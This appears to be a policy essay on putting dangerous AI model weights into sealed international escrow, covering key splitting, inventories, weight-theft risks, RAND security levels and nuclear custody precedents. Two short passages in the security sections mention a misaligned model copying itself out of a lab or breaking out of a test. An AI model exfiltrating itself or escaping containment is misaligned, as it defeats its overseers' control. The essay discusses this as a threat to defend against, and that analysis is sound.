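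In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all models it has publicly released, and any it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete. It also says Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even if the company closes. Sealing the weights under a treaty would therefore be compatible with the commitment, but a treaty that ordered deletion would override it.

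*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says these steps go beyond anything seen at other laboratories. OpenAI's nearest equivalent seems to be a farewell post to GPT-4 by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote, as quoted by LatestLY, that the company would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" to give to historians one day.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* repeated the commitment and listed six retired models. One of them, Claude Opus 4, was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, the cap in one of the treaty proposals, so an over-cap model is already in long-term storage.

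That storage is still a backup, since Anthropic holds both the files and the means to open them. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again and has promised nothing about outside inspection. The commitment may leave out unreleased models that few employees used, and it doesn't mention versions saved during training. A treaty could build on it, but would have to add a custodian, an inventory and a rule against Anthropic using the stored models.

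### From inventory to storage

A workable procedure could go like this:

1. The developer declares every file from which someone could run or rebuild the model. These include the final weights, checkpoints (versions saved during training), the base model before post-training, fine-tuned and compressed versions, and backups. Inspectors compare the list with storage logs and interview staff.
2. Inspectors run the final weights on agreed prompts and compare the results with outputs recorded while the model was in service. Otherwise the developer could hand over a weaker model or a damaged file.
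3. The developer adds everything needed to run the model, including its software, documentation and safeguards. A custodian that stored Fable 5's weights without its classifiers would later be unsealing Mythos 5.
4. On a machine with no network connection, the parties generate a key, encrypt the package and divide the key among several holders. They check that the holders can open a test copy, then destroy the machine's storage.
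5. The custodian puts the encrypted package on at least two drives, offline and at separate guarded sites, in case one fails.
6. Inspectors watch the developer erase or shred all the other declared copies.
7. Inspectors return regularly to check the seals and the file's digital fingerprint. They can take a fingerprint of the encrypted file without the key. When drives age, the custodian copies the file to new ones and destroys the old ones in front of witnesses.

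The inventory is the hardest step. Cloud companies may hold copies, and Anthropic notes that Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, as does Google on the version of its service that it manages, so a model may still be running there after Anthropic has switched it off. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes also kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though laboratories will probably end this practice. The inventory would be much easier for a company that had already moved its weights to a few monitored systems, which RAND considers a prerequisite for many other controls.

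Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with serving old models to the public. A one-terabyte model fits on a few drives, and Anthropic describes its own commitment to preserve weights as low-cost. The cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

### Dividing the key

A single key holder could break the escrow by taking a bribe or getting hacked, or make it permanent by losing the key. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces both risks by splitting a secret into several shares and requiring some minimum number of them to recover it.

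Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person dividing it picks a random multiplier, here 3, and computes

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11,

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The first holder gets f(1) = 10. The second gets f(2), which is 13 and so leaves 2, and the third gets f(3), which is 16 and leaves 5. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

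Two points determine a straight line, even in arithmetic modulo 11. If the first two holders meet, they can calculate that the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8 from x = 1 to x = 2, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Moving back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs of holders also get 7.

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that f(1) = 10, which fits a secret of 7 with a multiplier of 3, but also a secret of 0 with a multiplier of 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, and because the multiplier was random, all eleven remain equally likely. Cutting a key in half would be much less secure, because each holder would know half of it.

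A real key might have 256 bits, so the calculation would use a prime number larger than 2^256 instead of 11. To require three holders instead of two, the formula needs another random term, in x². Only the key has to be split this way, and each share is about as long as the key, so it would fit on a sheet of paper.

If each holder has a 1 percent chance in a given year of letting a thief copy a share, and a separate 1 percent chance of losing it, the arrangements compare as follows:

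| Who can open the file | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Any one of three | 3 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| Any two of three | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Only all three together | 0.0001 percent | 3 percent |

These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which wouldn't be true if they all used the same brand of safe or answered to the same government.

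Holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. In the example, adding 4x to the formula gives new shares of 3, 10 and 6. A thief who had copied the first holder's old share, 10, and later got the second holder's new share, also 10, would calculate a secret of 10 instead of 7. If the holders destroy their old shares, a thief has to steal two shares within the same period.

For its highest security level, RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover a key. Under a two-of-three scheme, losing two shares would then amount to deleting the model. Governments that later decided on deletion could destroy the shares, which would make only the copies encrypted under that key unusable.

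### Copies that nobody declared

Escrow controls only the copy the developer hands over. A fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but no test of a sealed file can show whether another copy exists.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Sealed escrow has the same problem, because the developer must delete every copy it doesn't hand over. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips, with one complete copy of the weights on every 100, and the developer saves a checkpoint each day for 90 days. Inspectors would have to account for 100 copies in the chips' memory and 90 checkpoints on disk, plus any backups. A checkpoint from the last week may be almost as capable as the final model but would have a completely different fingerprint.

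A retained base model is also a risk, because it has most of the final model's knowledge and none of its training to refuse. Whoever kept it could repeat some of the post-training on a small cluster.

Better records would help, but Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run wouldn't rule out a secret copy, because someone might extract the weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power draw. Ordinary copying is quick. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can move a terabyte in a little over two hours, and an employee could carry that much data out on a pocket-sized drive.

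A developer that has deleted all its copies of the weights therefore can't prove this to a rival state, and it can't be sure that nobody stole a copy before the procedure began.

Sealing a model's weights also does not contain the know-how used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. The staff who built a sealed model could help build another. For now they would need a training run large enough for inspectors to notice, but such runs will become harder to detect as training becomes more efficient.

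### What sealing achieves with an honest developer and a dishonest one

If the developer is honest and nobody has stolen the weights, sealing them gives more protection than any other restriction short of deletion. Nobody can misuse the model, because it has no users. The developer can't run it either, so it can't speed up research on a successor or break out of a badly configured test. Theft becomes much harder once the only copies are encrypted and offline. The protection also survives a change of management, a bankruptcy or a disgruntled employee, which even a well-meaning company can't rule out.

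A developer that has secretly kept a copy of the model can't sell access to it openly, because customers and inspectors would recognise it. Nor can the developer easily run the copy at scale in declared data centers if inspectors check which models run there. It would also have to hide the copy from most of its staff, any of whom might report it. These constraints make the copy less useful to a company that wanted the model for its revenue.

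They matter much less to someone who wants the model for a few important tasks. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would be enough to run it for planning attacks or working on better training methods. Sealing could make things worse in this case, because other states might relax their monitoring and honest companies would have given up models that the cheater still had. A government that directed the concealment could also silence the employees.

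Governments should therefore rely on escrow to protect against theft and the temptation to use a model, but should not take it as strong evidence that a rival has given anything up. Escrow doesn't replace monitoring of the developer's chips, which Barnett would require even with escrow for a catastrophically dangerous model. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers seem especially worthwhile, since inspectors have few other ways to find a hidden copy of the weights.

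### Security levels for weights

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale commonly used to rate how well a company guards its weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways of attacking a company to steal weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
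|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Centralised storage, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
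| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters |

The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. That dispute hardly affects escrow, because almost nobody needs access to a sealed model.

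In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and called for more research into protecting models at that level while they serve customers. A sealed model doesn't have to answer requests from the internet, so a vault should be able to get closer to SL5 than a company's working servers can. The vault would still need trustworthy guards, buildings and equipment.

The most detailed plan for reaching SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. It is meant to enable laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The design keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and a physical limit on bandwidth keeps them from leaving even if other defences fail. Only people with the highest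 clearance may enter sensitive areas unescorted, and only in pairs.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help, which is an argument for involving governments in custody. They also treat a misaligned model that might copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but they have no specific measures against it yet. Sealing the weights addresses that threat because a model can't act when it isn't running.

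Laboratories' current security is hard to judge because, according to the FAR.AI talk, their security levels are not public. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares their plans and finds that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect against states. Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4, OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI said nothing about future security. The comparison also expresses doubt that the companies will carry out these plans. The plans may have changed since, and senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. But the draft's target date implies that no laboratory had reached SL5 by March 2026, and Anthropic concedes that a determined state might well steal its weights. A custodian therefore shouldn't assume that the weights it receives from a laboratory are still secret.

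### One target for thieves

One objection to a central vault is that it gathers the most dangerous models in one place. Suppose five companies each guard one model, and each has a 1 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 4.9 percent. A single vault with the same 1 percent risk would be breached less often, but the thief would get all five models, so the expected number stolen is the same. If one stolen model would do nearly as much harm as five, the vault is safer unless it attracts enough extra attacks to raise its risk above 4.9 percent. It might, since every major intelligence service would know where the models were kept.

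If the keys are divided into shares, someone who steals the drives gets only encrypted files and would also have to obtain two shares from separate places to read them. If each model has its own key, decrypting one doesn't decrypt the others. The files don't need to be in one vault, and each could stay in a locked room at the company that trained the model, provided that the shares are elsewhere.

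Splitting custody into shares works well against hackers, burglars and a single corrupt official, but it is weaker against governments. RAND's list of attacks includes extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover, and a state with two of the three shares on its territory could seize them. The shares therefore have to be in different jurisdictions, so choosing who holds them is a diplomatic question as well as a technical one.

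Divided keys protect a model only while it stays sealed. To run it, the holders must combine their shares, and the weights must be readable inside the working chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and that manufacturers don't design these features to resist physical attack. Any authorised release should therefore use machines inside the guarded site, and the custodian should seal the model again afterwards under a new key.

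## International custody of nuclear materials, from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA fuel bank

Governments that place material in shared custody have to agree on who may access it and who hands theirs over first. They have argued about both questions for uranium and plutonium since 1946. The most ambitious schemes failed. The only sizeable stockpile an international body owns today is uranium for reactor fuel, which would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb.

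About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily and releases energy. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors (low-enriched uranium) and to around 90 percent for weapons. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can be used in weapons once a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel.

### An international owner

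In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan to control atomic energy. The result was the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

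The consultants unanimously rejected the first option they considered, a treaty that banned atomic weapons and sent inspectors to check compliance. Much of the process is the same for making reactor fuel and making explosives, so inspectors would have to guess at intentions. A single enrichment plant of one type then in use would have needed about 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own couldn't look for a factory that used a principle unknown to them. Above all, countries that suspected one another would have a strong motive to cheat.

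The report therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities out of national control. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the uranium mines, refineries and plants that made fissile material. Governments and companies could still run research reactors and some power stations under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

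The plan could work only because bombs need uranium. The consultants conceded that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from "clay or iron".

The Authority would have formally controlled the plants, but each would have been in some country's territory, where the host could seize it. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that no country would have a monopoly if the system collapsed, and to treat any seizure as a warning. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Other governments would therefore have had at most a year to respond.

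### Punishment and the order of steps

In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

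Baruch treated the Security Council veto as the central issue. Several Americans, including Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war over it whether or not the Council had voted. They were probably right about the great powers, though a veto could still have protected a smaller country allied with one of them.

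The order of steps was a bigger obstacle. The consultants had argued that the Authority must first gain control of raw materials, and that negotiators should settle when the United States would hand over its bombs and plants. The Acheson–Lilienthal report openly reassured Americans that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition. Baruch offered to dispose of the bombs only once a system of control was working and punishments were in place.

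The Baruch Plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the United States could have learned what it wanted to know and then walked away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace made the same objection at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and its research, and that the plan required it to give up both advantages before the United States decided whether to continue.

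### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations summarised his draft convention in a cable home that evening. Signatories would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy all stocks within three months. One committee would then discuss the exchange of scientific information, and another would work on policing and sanctions. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to destroy them before anyone could check on the others.

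Gromyko told the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947) that the American plan was one-sided and an attempt to secure a monopoly for one country. He said it postponed a ban indefinitely, because a full control system would take years to work out, while the United States went on making bombs and using them to pressure other nations. Governments had managed to ban poison gas, he argued, so they could ban atomic weapons now and continue to work on inspection. He accepted that violators should be punished, and even that inspectors could take some of their decisions by majority vote, but he insisted that sanctions go through the Security Council, with the veto intact.

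His colleague Andrei Vyshinsky later attacked international ownership itself. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records his complaint that the plan denied states' sovereignty and that the new body "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries". This is a serious objection to any custodian that controls something economies depend on, even if no one acts in bad faith.

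There was also bad faith on both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope of agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected one.

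Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined". Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and better diplomacy would not have changed that. The case shows how hard it is to agree on the order of steps when one side is ahead and the other is catching up, though Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single case can't show that international custody is impossible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. That treaty let them keep their weapons and restricted everyone else, so it required far less of them than the Baruch Plan would have.

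### The IAEA's unused depots

President Eisenhower proposed a smaller version of the Baruch Plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would each contribute some uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it in a bank "essentially immune to surprise seizure" and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The contributors would keep their weapons, but Eisenhower hoped that regular contributions would gradually shrink the military stockpiles.

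The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency is best known for its inspectors, but its Statute also lets it take custody of nuclear material. Under Article IX, members may make material available to the agency and either store it themselves or, with the agency's agreement, use its depots. The agency must protect material it holds against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure. It must also keep large amounts from accumulating in one country or region, a rule similar to one in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

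Article XII covers material that states already have. When the agency assists a project, or the parties ask it to apply safeguards, it may require a state to deposit any plutonium or other fissile material beyond what the state needs for approved peaceful uses. The agency must return the material promptly if the state asks for it for such a use.

The agency hardly used either power. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but the large depots were never built. The agency acted mostly as a broker, as in 1959, when Japan bought three tonnes of Canadian natural uranium through it for a research reactor. Uranium was more plentiful than people had feared. The main suppliers also preferred to deal with customers directly, because this gave them influence they would have lost through a common pool, and the customers had little reason to object.

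### Talks on plutonium storage

Interest in Article XII revived in the 1970s. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and several countries planned reprocessing plants that would separate plutonium by the tonne. If these countries deposited their surplus with the IAEA, no government could quietly build up a stockpile and later turn it into weapons. Article XII already gave the IAEA the legal power, so a group of government experts worked from 1978 to 1982 on how to use it.

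The experts could not agree on when a state should get its plutonium back. Countries with large reprocessing programmes wanted release to be almost automatic once the owner declared a peaceful use. Others wanted the agency to check that the owner had a real and immediate need, and to verify the use afterwards. A strict test would have let an international body hold up a national energy programme, while a loose one would have made the store little more than a guarded warehouse from which an owner could withdraw a bomb's worth on request. The experts also disagreed about how much plutonium was "excess", since a state could always plan another reactor to use the material.

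Their final report in 1982 set out competing versions and recommended none. Since 1997 nine countries, including the main holders, have followed voluntary guidelines under which they publish their stocks of civil plutonium each year, but they still hold the plutonium themselves.

Unlike Baruch's plan, this one had existing legal authority, involved participants who were mostly on good terms, and required nobody to give up a weapon. It still failed, because owners would not accept that another body might refuse to return their property. A company or government that deposits an over-cap model will have the same worry. The Statute's promise of prompt return is a warning about how much a custodian may have to concede.

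### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA finally bought a stockpile of its own. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to start a reserve of low-enriched uranium, on condition that governments provided another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed that money. The $150 million total was meant to cover the uranium and at least ten years of operation. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 plus contributions in kind, according to The Astana Times.

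The bank was meant to weaken one argument for building a national enrichment plant. A country that buys its fuel abroad may fear that a supplier will cut it off for political reasons. If it enriches its own uranium to avoid this, it also acquires most of what it needs to make weapons material.

Even this modest plan took 13 years. According to Frontline's *Nuclear Energy*, the IAEA's Board of Governors authorised the bank in December 2010 and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011. The Board approved a host agreement in June 2015, and the two sides signed it in August. A technical agreement accompanied it, as did a contract with the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk (Oskemen), which stores the uranium. The first delivery arrived in October 2019, and the second completed the stock on 10 December, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched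 uranium*. The Kazakh state company Kazatomprom and France's Orano supplied the uranium.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for three years, according to NS Energy's *IAEA to establish low enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan* (2015). The world has more than 400 power reactors, so the bank could help one country through one crisis but couldn't replace a major supplier.

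The IAEA's Board set the conditions for a sale in advance. A member state can buy if

1. it can't get fuel for a power reactor on the market, from another government or in any other way;
2. it has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards; and
3. the agency's latest safeguards report finds no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the Board has no safeguards issue about it under consideration.

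The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions, so governments don't need to hold a new vote. The buyer pays enough to restock the bank and may use the uranium only to make reactor fuel. It needs the agency's consent to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on. The buyer keeps the right to build its own enrichment plant.

No state is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. Even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, utilities that wanted to stop buying Russian fuel turned to other commercial suppliers. The bank is a form of insurance, so it can be useful without being drawn on, but it is hard to tell whether it has dissuaded any state from enriching uranium. The United Arab Emirates, one of its donors, renounced enrichment in 2009, before the Board had approved the bank.

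The IAEA fuel bank has worked because no state had to surrender anything and the material was already on sale. It is therefore good evidence that an international body can own and guard a stockpile on a host country's territory, but only weak evidence that states would hand over something they valued.

### The reserve at Angarsk and Iran's uranium

Russia set up a similar reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, earlier and faster. It signed an agreement with the IAEA in March 2010 and had the uranium in place by the end of that year.

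| | Ulba, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Owner before a sale | The IAEA | Russia |
| Who paid for the stock | Donors | Russia |
| Who approves a release | The IAEA's director general | The IAEA's director general, after which Russia must deliver |
| Stock complete | December 2019 | December 2010 |

The difference in ownership would matter most in a dispute with Russia. A customer that Russia had cut off would have to trust Russia to honour a separate promise about Angarsk. The Kazakh bank reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and shipments have to cross a neighbour's territory. The IAEA Board had to approve a transit agreement with Russia along with the host agreement, and the agency later made a transit agreement with China.

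Iran's case is a closer parallel to custody of material that a state already has and values. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, suggested that Iran might offer some of the rest to the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, The Express Tribune reported. Instead, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia in December 2015 in exchange for natural uranium, and inspectors could weigh both the shipment and what remained in Iran.

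The arrangement lasted only as long as the deal. Iran kept its centrifuges, and after the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran built up a new and more dangerous stock. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which by the IAEA's yardstick was enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. That month Russia offered to take the material and turn it into reactor fuel. Within days Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the United States followed, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the uranium was. Similarly, if over-cap models were placed in custody but the chips that trained them were left unmonitored, a state could rebuild the models it had given up.

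### Uranium and model weights

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is useful throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, that software is hard to detect, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a nuclear precedent can be useful even if AI policy doesn't copy it, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For custody, the most important differences between nuclear materials and AI models are physical.

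| | Enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs ore and an enrichment plant | Takes a copy command |
| Checking the stock | Weigh it and measure its enrichment | Check the file's fingerprint |
| Effect of use | Uses it up | Leaves the file unchanged |
| Making it safer | Dilute it | No reliable method |
| Moving it secretly | Needs heavy containers and vehicles | Needs a pocket-sized drive or a network connection |

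Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that uranium can't be in two places at once. For each site and period they calculate

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If the fuel bank in Kazakhstan starts the year with 90,000 kilograms of material, receives none and ships 30,000, it should have 60,000 left. Inspectors who find only 59,990 know that 10 kilograms are missing. A custodian of model weights could count files in the same way, but the count would not detect copying, because the original file stays in place however many copies are made.

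Nuclear accounting has its own limits. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well. But a thief who exploits this uncertainty still has to carry metal or powder out of a building, and the owner then has less plutonium.

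Model weights are not used up as reactor fuel is, and this difference matters as much as the ease of copying them. A reactor burns through 90 tonnes of fuel in three years, and the supplier can then refuse to sell more if the buyer has misbehaved. A custodian that releases weights gets no second chance to refuse. If it runs the model itself and hands over only the answers, it keeps this leverage, because a user with new questions has to come back. The fuel bank is thus a better precedent for supervised access to a model than for the release of its weights.

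Dilution has also let states dispose of dangerous material without wasting it. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia blended down 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Turning it back into weapons material would take an enrichment plant. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants hoped to get similar protection by supplying reactors with "denatured" material, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that the consultants' method doesn't work. Refusal training is more like that method than like dilution, because a little fine-tuning can undo it.

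The "clay or iron" test has a mixed result for AI. Training a frontier model depends on scarce, countable chips, much as a bomb depends on uranium, but running a leaked model takes very few of them. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who would apply the logic of nuclear controls to chips. They concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Baker, also cited in the review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if it focused on hardware. The nuclear record therefore supports custody or monitoring of chips better than a vault for weights.

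The politics of placing AI models in custody would be harder in some ways than the nuclear politics of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A government might give up surplus plutonium but still refuse to give up its best model. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima, which made the danger of nuclear weapons plain to everyone. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The history of uranium controls fits that conclusion, although the partial measures that followed the plan did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

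Model weights could be secured faster than bombs or enrichment plants. Dismantling an enrichment complex takes years, during which each side worries that the other will stop halfway. Two governments could encrypt their declared models on the same afternoon, with inspectors from each present at the other's site. This would remove much of the dispute over who goes first, though neither government would know whether the other had undeclared copies.

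## National or international custodians

Two governments that agree to seal their over-cap models still have to decide who keeps the files, who may run them, and what happens if one government leaves the agreement. Proposals and existing laws suggest five kinds of custodian.

| Custodian | Who can run the model | Who can stop it | What happens if a member withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under inspection | The developer and its customers | The developer or its home government | The inspectors leave and the developer keeps the weights |
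| A national government | Whoever that government approves | That government | It keeps the weights |
| Two rivals with a key each | Nobody, unless both agree | Either rival before unsealing; afterwards, whoever controls the machines | The file stays sealed, unless there is a spare key |
| An international technical body | Owners within its rules, and the body itself for tests | The body, subject to its members' vetoes | It depends on which country the files and chips are in |
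| A single multinational laboratory | The laboratory's staff | Its management and member states | The host country can seize the site, and departing staff keep what they know |

None of these custodians can prove that a member has no hidden copy, so the choice between them matters mainly for known copies.

### The developer under inspection

Leaving the weights where they are creates no extra copy that could be stolen, and the developer already has the staff and software to run and repair the model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mostly takes this approach. It lets large data centers stay in private hands as long as inspectors monitor them, and its testing rules don't give a state access to a model it didn't train unless the owner agrees.

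The developer can stop the model at any time, but an outsider needs legal authority to make the developer stop it. The technical body can order a pause in training runs, while the home government would normally be the one to stop ordinary use of an existing model, as in the US order of June 2026. If that government left the treaty and no exit conditions applied, the developer could drop every restriction the same day.

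The main objection to company custody is that the company would be guarding a product it earns money from. Scher and colleagues also warn that, under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Over-cap models are far less powerful than a superintelligence, but a similarly small group of executives controls them now. Inspectors who find an abuse can only report it.

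### National custody and the AI Diffusion Rule

A government can vet guards through its intelligence services, prosecute thieves and order an immediate shutdown. In a democracy, courts and voters can also hold it to account, which a company's customers can't do.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling where companies could keep model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to any foreign country, and the Bureau would normally refuse the licence. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places the Bureau considered low-risk, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, didn't need a licence if they took specified security measures. They could store the weights almost anywhere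 except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule also covered foreign models whose developers had used chips made with American technology.

The Bureau reasoned that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, after which further copying would be hard to prevent. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weights of smaller models were already stored all over the world. This threshold is a hundred times the strictest proposed cap, and the rule would have covered Claude Opus 4 but not GPT-4.

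The rule restricted where a company could send a model's weights but not how it used them. A company could run a covered model in the United States as it liked and sell access abroad through an API. Open-weight models were exempt, so a company could publish its weights for everyone without the licence it would otherwise need to send them to one firm in Brazil. The Bureau defended this exemption for the time being because no known open-weight model exceeded the threshold and it judged that the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks.

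Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, under a new administration, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later it had still not taken the formal steps to rescind it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government had five years to pursue violations.

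Gayed reported in December, in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), that the Bureau had formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau's latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, mainly concerns chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The Bureau explains in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that companies could get around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

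This history would make it hard for a rival to trust American custody. One administration made the rule and the next dropped it two days before companies had to comply, so a foreign government could hardly rely on a similar law to last for decades. The Bureau's reasoning would also worry a rival. The Bureau described technological leadership as a core national security interest, and it had restricted chip exports in 2022 partly because it expected foreign armed forces to use advanced AI for planning, logistics and autonomous systems. Chinese officials could expect American forces to use any model in American custody for the same purposes.

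Supporters of national custody can reply that a government may refuse to join a treaty that bars it from using its best models for military purposes. Letting each state guard and use its own models may be the only arrangement that the United States and China would accept at first. That arrangement would prevent theft by third parties, but it would not give either country much reassurance about the other.

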